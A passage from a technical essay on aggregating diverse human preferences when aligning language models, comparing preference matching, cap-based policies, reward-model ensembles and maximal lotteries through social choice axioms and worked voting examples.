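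Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which a minority's answer almost disappears. It can happen even with a perfect reward model. They show that replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance (the f-divergences) doesn't solve the problem, and that stopping training early only reduces it.

As evidence, they sampled pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, since each additional token lowers a text's probability. If so, some of the imbalance has little to do with opinions. A model might assign a long defence of a policy a far lower probability than a short attack on it, and still defend the policy in half its answers.

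### Matching the scores

Their remedy is to drop the reference model and reward the policy for spreading its output. The new objective is to maximize

Σ π(a) · (r(a) − log π(a)).

The second part of the sum is the policy's *entropy*, which is largest when all answers are equally likely. The probabilities must add up to one, so we introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative for each answer to zero: r(a) − log π(a) − 1 = λ. Hence log π(a) equals r(a) plus a constant, and

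π(a) = exp(r(a)) / Σ exp(r(b)), with the sum over all answers b.

For any two answers a and b, π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)) now equals the Bradley–Terry probability that a is preferred to b. Xiao and colleagues also start from an unknown bonus that depends on π(a), derive a differential equation that it must satisfy for this match to hold, and find that entropy is the only solution apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The bonus must also have a weight of exactly one. Any other weight τ makes the probabilities proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), which exaggerates the preferences if τ is below one and flattens them if it is above one.

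This works badly on real text, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish. A text that scores 20 points below a good answer is about 500 million times less likely, but OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so the gibberish is more likely in total. When OPT-1.3B was trained this way, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

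They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers that the reference model considers reasonably likely, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. To test this conditional version, they compared the relative probabilities that the trained model and the reward model gave to two answers for each test prompt. The average divergence was 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 for standard RLHF, and 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16.

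These are real improvements, but the remaining gaps are large. Even the best result is about as far from the target as a policy that always chose one answer from a pair the reward model rated equally, which would have a divergence of 0.69. The conditional method also mostly lowered the entropy it was supposed to encourage. On Llama-2-7B, in the setting with the headline result, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. The experiment supports the idea that a developer can move a model towards its reward scores, but it hardly shows that matching works for language models in general.

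### When matching equals random dictatorship

The correspondence is exact with two answers. The first-order condition reduces to σ(r(a) − r(b)) = P(a beats b), so π(a) is the share of voters who prefer a, which is also a's first-choice share.

With three or more answers, matching reproduces the voters' first-choice shares exactly if their rankings follow the *Plackett–Luce model*. This model builds a ranking from the top, choosing each answer from those that remain with probability proportional to exp(r(a)). The first-choice shares are therefore proportional to exp(r(a)). The model also implies Bradley–Terry comparisons with the same scores, because when the process first picks either a or b, it picks a with probability exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), whatever it picked before. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons thus recovers r, and matching turns r back into the first-choice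 shares.

For example, suppose the exponentials of the scores for R, G and B are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. Then 50 percent of voters rank R first, 30 percent rank G first and 20 percent rank B first. Three rankings put R above G: R > G > B, with a share of 0.5 × 3/5 = 30 percent; R > B > G, with 20 percent; and B > R > G, with 0.2 × 5/8 = 12.5 percent. Together they make up 62.5 percent of voters, or 5/8, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

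In a Plackett–Luce population, every possible ranking has some supporters, so no preference is unanimous. If the developer removes an answer, its supporters divide among the other answers in proportion to those answers' existing shares. The eleven-voter profile breaks this rule because both voters who rank B first rank R second. In a Plackett–Luce population, random dictatorship would give the same lottery whether the developer filtered out B before or after the draw.

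Neither of our two profiles fits the model, and matching gives the wrong shares for both. The table shows percentages, assuming that the developer compares all pairs equally often.

| | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five voters, random dictatorship | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Five voters, matching | 51.3 | 10.9 | 37.8 |
| Eleven voters, random dictatorship | 45.5 | 36.4 | 18.2 |
| Eleven voters, matching | 36.5 | 41.3 | 22.2 |

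In both profiles, the most likely answer changes. In the five-voter profile, the model also gives G about one time in nine, even though every voter prefers R to G.

Matching can differ from random dictatorship even when the Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons perfectly. Suppose half the voters rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Voters split evenly on every pair, so equal scores fit the comparisons exactly, and matching gives each answer probability 1/3. Random dictatorship gives a and c probability 1/2 each and b probability 0.

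The precise condition comes from putting the first-choice shares w into the first-order condition. If every answer has some first-choice support, matching equals random dictatorship exactly when, for each a,

Σ w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)) = Σ P(a beats b), with both sums over the other answers b.

A Plackett–Luce population satisfies this condition for every pair separately. Other profiles can satisfy it by coincidence. For example, in a perfectly balanced three-way cycle, both rules give each answer probability 1/3 even though the Bradley–Terry model fits none of the pairs. The correspondence fails if an answer with a finite score is nobody's first choice, because exp(r(a)) is never zero.

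This failure has one advantage: it can give compromises a high probability. In the earlier example, a hundred voters have different favourites and all rank d second. If they split evenly over every pair of favourites, d still beats each favourite by 99 to 1. The exponential of d's score is therefore 99 times that of each favourite's, and matching gives d a probability of 99/199, or almost half. Someone who wants a model to offer compromises might reasonably prefer this to random dictatorship.

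### Which axioms survive

The table compares the three rules, again assuming equally frequent comparisons and unrestricted scores.

| | Random dictatorship | Maximizing | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post efficiency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak Pareto efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proportionality | Yes, with α = 1 | No | Only with smaller α |
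| Condorcet consistency | No | No | No |
| Clone consistency | Yes | No | No |
| Strategyproofness | Yes | No | No |

If everyone prefers a to b, a has the higher Borda count and so the higher score. Matching therefore makes a more likely than b, but still gives b some probability. Population consistency holds because two groups with the same policy must have the same score differences, and therefore the same win rates, and pooling the groups leaves those win rates unchanged. Matching is monotone because raising a above b in some rankings increases a's win rate and lowers b's by the same amount, and no other answer's score can then rise by more than a's.

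Matching is proportional only in a weak sense. Every answer with first-choice support gets some probability, but the guaranteed amount can be tiny when there are many answers. Suppose there are fifty answers, half the voters rank answer a first, the other half rank it last, and the voters split evenly over every other pair. All fifty scores are then equal, so a gets only 2 percent of the output. This is a serious defect if the purpose of matching is to represent people who disagree sharply.

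Matching fails clone consistency because adding G to the five-voter election lowers B's probability from 60 percent to 38 percent. It isn't strategyproof either. Suppose one of the two R voters actually ranks the options R, B, G. If everyone votes honestly, R and B each get 47 percent. If this voter instead moves B to last place, the result is the original five-voter profile, where R gets 51 percent, so a voter who cares only about getting R gains by lying.

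Even weak Pareto efficiency depends on the developer being free to give each answer any score, but a real reward model computes every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the score is a linear function of fixed features of the text, the fitted model can rank b above a even when every annotator prefers a. Changing the parameters to correct that pair would worsen the fit on other comparisons that matter more to the total loss. Later work extended the result to richer classes of reward model.

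### Matching group by group

Xiao and colleagues (2025) accept that a single set of scores can't represent every population, and they propose a stronger axiom, *group preference matching*. The developer divides the voters into groups whose comparisons each fit the Bradley–Terry model, applies matching within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size. Such a division always exists, because each voter can form a group alone. A single voter's ranking fits the model in the limit as the score gaps grow without bound, and matching then gives that voter's first choice. Averaging these first choices over all the voters gives random dictatorship.

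They also claim, incorrectly, that every valid division gives the same average. Treated as one group, the population split between a, b, c and c, b, a fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly and gives each answer 1/3, but treating each voter as a separate group gives a and c 1/2 each. They assume in the proof that a group's matching distribution is the average of its members' distributions, which is generally false. The axiom therefore needs a rule for choosing the groups. If the rule makes each voter a separate group, the axiom requires random dictatorship.

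In practice, they suggest using first-choice shares as the target. The developer would replace P(a beats b) in the loss with w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)), so that the fitted scores match the shares exactly. This would work only if the developer already knew the shares. Using a game between policies doesn't easily solve the problem, because Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee preference matching in general.

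Another approach, described by Halpern and colleagues, replaces the single reward model with a small collection fitted so that together the models reproduce the observed share for every pair. A developer could then draw one model at random for each request and return the answer it scores highest, which would be a random dictatorship among reward models. But collections that reproduce the same shares can return different answers. Two models that rank the answers a, b, c and c, b, a produce an even split on every pair, and so do two that rank them b, a, c and c, a, b. The first collection never returns b, while the second returns it half the time.

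## Estimating first-choice shares from pairwise comparisons

Two populations of voters can produce identical comparisons, like the two collections of reward models just described. In one population, half the voters rank the answers a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. In the other, half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but b's first-choice share is zero in the first and one half in the second. A training method that receives only the pooled pairwise shares gets the same data from both, so it must return the same policy. Random dictatorship requires a different policy for each population, so no such method can implement it, however many comparisons are collected.

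The problem also arises without ties. Kim and colleagues compare two populations ranking the answers a, b and c. The first is split equally between the rankings a > b > c, b > a > c and c > a > b. In the second, two thirds of voters rank them a > b > c and one third rank them c > b > a. In both populations, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by two to one. Yet a is the first choice of one third of voters in the first population and two thirds in the second.

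With three answers a, b and c, a voter who ranks a first gives it two wins, one who ranks it second gives it one, and one who ranks it last gives it none. So P(a beats b) + P(a beats c) equals 1 plus a's first-choice share minus its last-choice share. The comparisons determine the difference between those two shares but not the shares themselves. For example, an answer that half the voters rank first and half rank last has the same sum as one that everyone ranks second.

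### A cap on each share

The comparisons do limit what the first-choice shares can be. Everyone who ranks a first prefers a to b, so w(a) can't exceed P(a beats b), and the same holds for every other rival. Kim and colleagues therefore define a cap for each answer, which is its share of the vote in its worst pairwise contest:

u(a) = min P(a beats b), taken over every other answer b.

Their policy makes each answer's probability proportional to its cap:

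π(a) = u(a) / Σ u(b), with the sum over all answers b.

Since u(a) ≥ w(a), this policy satisfies π(a) ≥ w(a) / Σ u(b). The rule is therefore proportional with α = 1 / Σ u(b), which the developer can calculate from the comparisons without knowing the true shares. The caps sum to at least 1 because the first-choice shares sum to 1. If the caps sum to exactly 1, each cap equals the true share, and the policy is the random dictatorship lottery.

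Both of our profiles meet this condition. In the five-voter profile, the worst pairwise result is 2/5 for R (against B), 0 for G (against R), and 3/5 for B. The table gives the results for all the examples so far.

| | Caps | Sum of caps | Policy | Guaranteed α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five voters (R, G, B) | 2/5, 0, 3/5 | 1 | 2/5, 0, 3/5 | 1 |
| Eleven voters (R, G, B) | 5/11, 4/11, 2/11 | 1 | 5/11, 4/11, 2/11 | 1 |
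| Two-to-one majorities (a, b, c) | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Even splits (a, b, c) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |

Preference matching gave the wrong shares for the five and eleven voters, so the caps make better use of the same data. In the even-split case, preference matching gives every answer 1/3, including the one that nobody ranks first. An answer that half the voters rank first therefore gets only two thirds of its true share of 1/2.

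If the developer knows only the caps, setting probabilities in proportion to them maximizes the worst-case ratio of probability to share. The share w(a) of any answer a can be as high as its cap u(a), so the lowest possible ratio for that answer is π(a)/u(a). The smallest of these ratios is largest when they are all equal.

With three answers, the developer can learn only the caps from the comparisons. Voters who rank a first can divide between the rankings a, b, c and a, c, b in any proportion, so any shares within the caps can fit the comparisons. With four or more answers, the lower part of each ranking must also be consistent, which can rule out some shares that the caps allow. Kim and colleagues show that the caps would be exact for any number of answers if voters could have cyclic preferences among the answers below their favourite.

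### The limit of 2/M

Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee a constant α above 2/M for M answers. Suppose voters split evenly on every pair of answers. Any policy must give some answer a probability of at most 1/M. The data are consistent with half the voters ranking that answer first and the other half ranking it last. Its first-choice share would then be 1/2, so the policy would give it at most 2/M of that share.

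Their own rule always reaches this limit. For any two answers a and b, u(a) + u(b) ≤ P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1. Summing over all pairs gives Σ u(a) ≤ M/2, so α is at least 2/M. This lower bound is two thirds with three answers and 4 percent with fifty. Preference matching gave an answer 2 percent of the output when half the voters ranked it first among fifty. This defect comes from the data as much as from the method, because no rule that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee a polarizing answer a larger share.

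The caps also can't distinguish a compromise from a favourite. In the earlier example, where a hundred voters have different favourites and all rank d second, d's cap is 0.99 and each favourite's is 0.01. The policy gives d a probability of 99/199, or almost half, exactly as preference matching does. The same comparisons could have come from a population where 99 voters rank d first and one ranks it last.

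The rule is monotone, because moving an answer up can only raise its cap and lower the others. It is also ex post efficient, because an answer that everyone ranks below some other answer has a cap of zero. Gibbard's theorem then implies that the rule isn't strategyproof, although Kim and colleagues bound how much a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting.

Normalizing the caps fails clone consistency. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a to b, and the developer adds a paraphrase of a that half the voters prefer to the original. The caps are now 0.5 for each version of a and 0.4 for b. They sum to 1.4, so b's probability falls from 40 percent to 29 percent.

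Population consistency fails too. Suppose that alternative a gets 30 percent against b and 50 percent against c in one group, that it gets 50 percent against b and 30 percent against c in another group of equal size, and that b and c tie in both. Then a's share of the output is 23 percent for either group alone but 29 percent for the combined group.

### Trading proportionality for majority rule

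Proportionality is incompatible with Condorcet consistency, which a developer might want so that the policy favours an answer that beats all the others. As the five-voter profile showed, this is true even for a rule that uses every voter's full ranking. It can be proved with just two answers, a and b. If 60 percent of voters prefer a to b, Condorcet consistency requires π(b) = 0, while proportionality requires π(b) ≥ 0.4α, which is above zero.

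Kim and colleagues therefore offer a compromise with an adjustable parameter β ≥ 0:

π(a) ∝ u(a) · exp(β · u(a)).

At β = 0 this is the original rule. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest cap, which is the winner under *minimax*, an older voting method. This limit is Condorcet consistent, because a Condorcet winner has a cap above 1/2 and every other answer loses to it and so has a cap below 1/2. The eleven voters have no Condorcet winner, and in the limit the policy always gives R.

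In the five-voter profile, B's probability rises from 60 percent at β = 0 to 65 percent at β = 1 and 92 percent at β = 10. At β = 10, R gets 8 percent of the output although 40 percent of voters rank it first, so α has fallen to about 0.2. B reaches 99 percent at a β of about 21, but if two answers split 51 to 49, the leading answer needs a β of about 228 to reach 99 percent. A moderate β therefore strongly favors the majority's answer when the majority is clear and stays near proportionality when opinion is almost evenly divided, which seems sensible.

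### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs and measured the policy's win rate, its proportionality and how much a group could gain by misreporting. The win rate is how often people prefer a film drawn from the policy to one drawn uniformly at random. Proportionality is the smallest ratio of a film's probability to its true first-choice share. They could calculate the true shares because they had the full rankings.

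As β increased, the win rate rose from 0.599 to 0.778 and proportionality fell from 0.487 to 0. Standard RLHF had a win rate of 0.778, and Nash learning, which aims for a maximal lottery, had one of 0.771. Both had a proportionality of 0.

The result at β = 0 is good for a method that uses no first-choice data, but the caps were loose. They averaged 0.189, whereas the true shares of 20 films must average 0.05. The caps therefore added up to about 3.8, so the developer could have guaranteed a proportionality of only about 0.26 from the comparisons alone.

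The test also had far more data per pair than language model developers usually have, about 526 comparisons for each of the 190 pairs of films. Fewer comparisons mean more random error in the observed shares, which tends to make the cap too low because the cap is the smallest of those shares. With only one label per pair, every observed share is 0 or 1, and an answer that loses a single comparison gets a cap of zero.

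A language model can't compare an answer with every possible rival, so Kim and colleagues also train the model to predict, from a prompt and an answer, the rival most likely to beat that answer. Training penalizes it for choosing rivals that lost. They use these predictions to estimate the caps, then train the policy towards the probabilities that the formula gives. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

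They applied this to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in two settings. The first was a colour test, for which they wrote ten versions of the question "what is your favourite colour?" and allowed ten colours as answers. They simulated 1,000 voters by adding individual noise to a shared set of scores, then drew 10,000 comparisons from these voters. The second setting used 52,000 prompts from Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of instructions. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote one answer for each of two imagined groups, which made up 80 and 20 percent of the population. In one version, one group wanted answers for an elementary school pupil and the other wanted answers for a PhD student. In the other version, one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward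 model. Win rates are measured against the original Qwen model.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: win rate | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.696 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Colour: proportionality | 0.088 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise: win rate | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| Expertise: proportionality | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
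| Style: win rate | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| Style: proportionality | 0.501 | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

I think the colour results are much less encouraging than Kim and colleagues suggest. They take the results as confirmation that β controls the trade-off in a language model. With ten colours, the exact rule guarantees a proportionality of at least 0.2, but the trained model reached only 0.088. A model that ignored the voters and picked colours uniformly would have scored at least 0.1.

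The differences between columns are also far too large for β to explain, so something else in the training must have caused most of the change. Raising β from 0 to 0.0001 can change the ratio between two probabilities by at most 0.01 percent, but proportionality fell by almost three quarters. Raising it to 1 can lower a probability by at most a factor of 2.7, but proportionality fell by a factor of roughly 300.

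The Alpaca tests have only two types of answer, so the exact rule would reproduce the 80 to 20 split and score 1. The best scores were 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style. If the smaller group was the underrepresented one, it got about 3 percent of the answers in the expertise test and 10 percent in the style test, instead of 20 percent.

Measurement error may account for some of the gap, because GPT-4.1 had to sort every output into one of the two types, including answers that fit neither. In the colour test, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of the ten colours directly from the model, but few real prompts have a short list of possible answers. They describe their experiments as initial evidence. The theory is much stronger than the evidence so far that language models can be trained to follow it.

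### Sampling from fitted voters

Another approach treats an ensemble of reward models, like those described earlier, as voters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a weight. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers a and b, the total weight of the models that prefer a to b equals the share of annotators who do. The developer trains one policy for each reward model, and for each request the system can draw a policy with probability equal to its reward model's weight. If each policy always gives the answer its reward model scores highest, the system is a random dictatorship with the reward models as voters.

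Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt when the developer knows every share exactly. Approximate calibration needs few models, for the same reason that an opinion poll needs few respondents. If we draw k real voters at random, the share of them who prefer a to b has an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). Some group of 25 voters therefore has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, however large the population.

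This argument shows that a small ensemble exists but gives no way to find it, since the developer never sees any voter's full preferences. Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the observed shares, train each later one on the remaining error, and adjust the weights after each addition. They built ensembles of eight models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets with several annotators per comparison. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward model, and the gains tapered off at about six.

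That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds because it assumes that the single model predicts unanimous agreement on every pair. On a 63 to 37 split, such a model's squared error is at least 0.37², or about 0.14. A Bradley–Terry model might also beat the benchmark if the developer used its predicted probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, instead of just the order of its scores.

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration doesn't solve the identification problem either. If the real voters rank the answers a, b, c and c, b, a, an ensemble with the rankings b, a, c and c, a, b is perfectly calibrated but never returns a, the favourite of half the population. The ensemble matches one electorate that fits the comparisons, but its proportionality for the real one is zero. The rule based on caps guarantees 2/3 for every electorate that fits. The two approaches agree when the caps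 add up to 1, because only one set of first-choice shares then fits the comparisons. Any perfectly calibrated ensemble would therefore give the correct lottery for our five and eleven voters.

Ensembles have a practical advantage, though, because each fitted voter is a complete reward model that can score answers to new prompts and that developers can inspect before use. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population and lose only a limited amount of calibration. Removing them would help with the dangerous minority answers that random dictatorship lets through, but harmless minorities with unusual tastes would also lose their representation.

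### Asking for more than one comparison

The simplest remedy is to collect better data. With three answers, asking people which one they like best is enough. Asking each person two questions and keeping the replies together also works, because the share of people who prefer a to both b and c is a's first-choice share. In the even-split case, nobody prefers b to both other answers if half the voters rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, but half the voters do if the two rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b.

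With four answers, neither best-of-three questions nor pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough to determine first-choice shares. In one population, a quarter of the voters rank a last and the rest rank it second. In another, a quarter rank a first and the rest rank it third. Within each group of voters, every order of the other three answers is equally common. Both populations give the same results for both kinds of question, but a's first-choice share is 0 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Larger sets therefore require questions that cover more answers at once, or assumptions about the structure of preferences.

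*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a voter's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, with weights that vary by voter. One comparison per voter reveals only the average weights. That is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to tell an indifferent population from one split between opposite views. Two comparisons per voter reveal the whole distribution of weights, from which a developer could calculate the first-choice shares for any set of answers. One comparison per voter also reveals the distribution if voters report whether their preference is strong.

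With this method, voters don't need to answer more questions as the number of possible answers grows. But it relies on two assumptions that are hard to meet with real text, namely that the features capture everything voters care about, and that the developer can find a prompt and two answers that differ in any chosen combination of features.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion with different assumptions. They assume that utilities across the population follow a multivariate normal distribution, which allows people who like one answer to tend to like or dislike another. If all the answers have the same average utility, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are, so pairwise data can't be used to estimate them. Best-of-three choices identify the averages and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary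 zero point and scale that don't affect anyone's choice.

Labels also contain mistakes, and repeating a question helps with those. Suppose the five voters report the wrong preference 20 percent of the time, as in the earlier rough model of annotator error. The caps become 0.44 for R, 0.20 for G and 0.56 for B, so the policy returns G one time in six, even though every voter prefers R to G. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from this kind of noise, or from people who have no preference but must choose anyway.

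Asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. If a population divides evenly into two firm camps and each answer has a 20 percent chance of error, two different people disagree 50 percent of the time, and one person asked twice disagrees with their own earlier answer 32 percent of the time. If everyone is guessing, both figures are 50 percent. Letting people abstain identifies those with no preference. A developer could ask a small sample of annotators to repeat their comparisons, estimate the error rate, and correct the shares before calculating the caps.

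Halpern and colleagues note in their survey of the field that developers often convert annotators' rankings of several answers into separate pairwise labels. A developer who kept the original rankings could count the first-choice shares for that set of answers directly, because each ranking shows the annotator's first choice among them.

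## Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries depend only on the pairwise margins, so a developer who knows how the population divides on every pair of answers can compute them exactly. The same pairwise data can leave first-choice shares undetermined.

### The margin game

Suppose two players each pick an answer without seeing the other's choice. If the first picks a and the second picks b, the first player's payoff is m(a, b), the margin of a over b, and the second player's is −m(a, b). Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) call this the *margin game* in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. If the players instead choose at random, the first using lottery p and the second using lottery q, the first player's average payoff is the expected margin of p over q, written E(p, q).

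A lottery p is maximal if E(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q. In other words, if we draw one answer from p, another from q and a voter at random, the voter is at least as likely to prefer the answer from p as the answer from q.

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that a maximal lottery exists. Let v be the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee. By the theorem, the highest average payoff that the second player can guarantee is −v. The two players have the same options and face the same margins, so they can guarantee the same amount. Therefore v = −v, so v = 0. The first player thus has a lottery that guarantees an average payoff of zero, and any such lottery is maximal.

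To find one, it is enough to test p against each single answer, because the expected margin against a lottery is an average of the expected margins against single answers. The developer therefore needs numbers p(a) that satisfy three conditions:

- p(a) ≥ 0 for every answer a
- Σ p(a) = 1
- Σ p(a) · m(a, b) ≥ 0 for every answer b, with the sum over a

All three are linear, so standard linear programming software can find the lottery in time polynomial in the number of answers. This is practical for fifty answers but not for all possible texts, so Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a policy towards the lottery.

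If the number of voters is odd and nobody's ranking has ties, there is exactly one maximal lottery. With an even number, ties between answers in the majority vote can allow several. In the earlier example of a disputed policy, one voter ranks the answers a, c, b and the other ranks them b, c, a. Every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal, including one that picks a or b with equal probability and one that always picks the compromise c. Such profiles are rare in large electorates, and adding any one voter makes the maximal lottery unique.

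### The lotteries for five and eleven voters

In the five-voter profile, B beats R and G by a margin of 1/5 each, so the lottery that always returns B never has a negative expected margin. Any lottery that sometimes returns R or G loses to B. The only maximal lottery therefore returns B with certainty, and the same argument applies to any Condorcet winner.

In the eleven-voter profile, every answer loses to another, so no single answer is maximal. A mixture of two answers fails too, because one of the two beats the other and therefore beats the mixture. All three answers must have some probability. Since E(p, p) = 0 and a maximal lottery never has a negative expected margin, its expected margin against every answer that it sometimes returns must be exactly zero. Multiplying the margins by eleven gives three equations:

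- against R: 1 · p(B) − 3 · p(G) = 0
- against G: 3 · p(R) − 7 · p(B) = 0
- against B: 7 · p(G) − 1 · p(R) = 0

The solution gives R probability 7/11, G 1/11 and B 3/11. In any three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

| | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five voters, random dictatorship | 2/5 | 0 | 3/5 |
| Five voters, maximal lottery | 0 | 0 | 1 |
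| Eleven voters, random dictatorship | 5/11 | 4/11 | 2/11 |
| Eleven voters, maximal lottery | 7/11 | 1/11 | 3/11 |

G has the highest Borda count among the eleven voters but gets the lowest probability. Its Borda count comes mainly from a 9 to 2 win over B. In the margin game, that win counts only when the opponent plays B, and an opponent who expects G will play R. Unpenalized reward maximization would produce a policy that always answers G, which would tie with the maximal lottery but lose to a policy that always answers R.

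### Sixty years of rediscovery

Germain Kreweras published the idea in 1965, in a version that uses only the winner of each pair. For the eleven voters, that version gives each colour a probability of one third. Fishburn arrived at maximal lotteries independently in 1984 and studied them in more detail, taking the size of each margin into account.

Many others have since found the same rule, including economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists, according to Brandl and colleagues. Felsenthal and Machover called it the game theory procedure in 1992. They thought nothing could be fairer than such a lottery, but wanted public opinion consulted before anyone used it in elections. Rivest and Shen recommended it for practical use in 2010.

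Machine learning researchers who study algorithms that learn by comparing pairs of options call a maximal lottery a *von Neumann winner*. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandt and Brandl, 2022) also counts Nash averaging, a 2018 method for evaluating game-playing programs, as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries. Lanctot and colleagues disagree, because Nash averaging solves a game built from scores rather than votes.

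### Why two consistency axioms lead to majority rule

The best-known argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem of Brandl and colleagues. It shows that, under mild conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. No rule that selects winners without assigning them probabilities satisfies both.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency because the margins of a merged electorate are weighted averages of the two groups' margins. A lottery with no negative expected margin in either group therefore has none in the merged electorate.

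To illustrate composition consistency, suppose a developer adds R′, a paraphrase of R, to the eleven-voter profile, and seven voters prefer R′ to R. The two versions have the same margins against G and B, so their combined probability is still 7/11. All of it goes to R′ because a majority prefers R′ to R.

Composition consistency also rules out proportional shares. Suppose a share *s* of voters ranks three answers *a*, *b*, *c*, and everyone else ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Let *g* be the probability that the rule gives an answer in a two-way choice when a share *s* of voters prefers it. Because *b* and *c* are neighbours in both rankings, they are clones, so the rule must treat the election as a choice between *a* and the pair, and *a* gets probability *g*. But *a* and *b* are also neighbours in both rankings. Together they get probability *g* against *c*, and *a* gets a fraction *g* of that,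 or *g*². So *g* = *g*², and *g* must be 0 or 1.

Any rule with this property must put all the probability on one of two answers, except at profiles where it allows several lotteries. Population consistency and equal treatment of the answers then imply that the rule switches between them at exactly one half, which is majority rule. Random dictatorship satisfies population consistency and clone consistency but gives a probability s in this example, where composition consistency requires s².

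A developer who wants a 60 to 40 division of opinion to appear in the output must therefore reject composition consistency. That seems reasonable, because clone consistency already stops paraphrases from taking probability away from other answers. Composition consistency is stronger and also requires the whole electorate to decide between two paraphrases, including the voters who want neither.

Brandl and Brandt's 2026 revision extends the theorem to finite electorates. It also proves a version that relaxes one condition to clone consistency and adds *weak Condorcet consistency*: if an alternative loses to no other, the rule must allow the lottery that always returns it. Maximal lotteries are the only rule with rational probabilities that satisfies this condition, population consistency and clone consistency. Random dictatorship satisfies population consistency and clone consistency, so in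 this version only the majority-rule condition, weak Condorcet consistency, separates it from maximal lotteries.

Population consistency is needed too. If we cube every margin before solving the game, the rule is still composition consistent and Condorcet consistent, but not population consistent. For the eleven voters, it gives R 92 percent, B 7 percent and G 0.3 percent.

Both theorems assume infinitely many possible alternatives. Brandl and Brandt show that when the number is finite but at least five, other rules can also satisfy the two consistency axioms, although these rules stay close to maximal lotteries. Texts up to a maximum length form a finite set, so the uniqueness result holds only approximately for language models.

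### Arrow's conditions

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem concerns methods for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking. One of its conditions is that the group must respect unanimous preferences. Another, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is that the group's preference between two options may depend only on how voters compare those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, any method that meets all the theorem's conditions makes one voter a dictator.

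*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) avoids this result by letting the group compare lotteries and have cyclic preferences. If there are at least five alternatives and voters may rank them in any order, exactly one method that treats voters equally satisfies both of Arrow's conditions. Under this method, the group prefers p to q whenever E(p, q) > 0, and its top choices are the maximal lotteries.

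Random dictatorship can't arise this way. If the group prefers a to b, it also prefers a to any mixture of the two, and if it is indifferent between a and b, all mixtures of them tie. A 60 to 40 mixture is therefore never the group's only top choice.

The theorem requires each voter to prefer lottery p to lottery q if p is more likely to return the better answer, no matter how much better. With four alternatives, even one voter's preferences can form a cycle. A voter who ranks the answers a, b, c, d must prefer a guaranteed c to a gamble with a 40 percent chance of a and a 60 percent chance of d. The same voter must prefer that gamble to one with a 60 percent chance of b and a 40 percent chance of d, and must prefer this second gamble to the guaranteed c.

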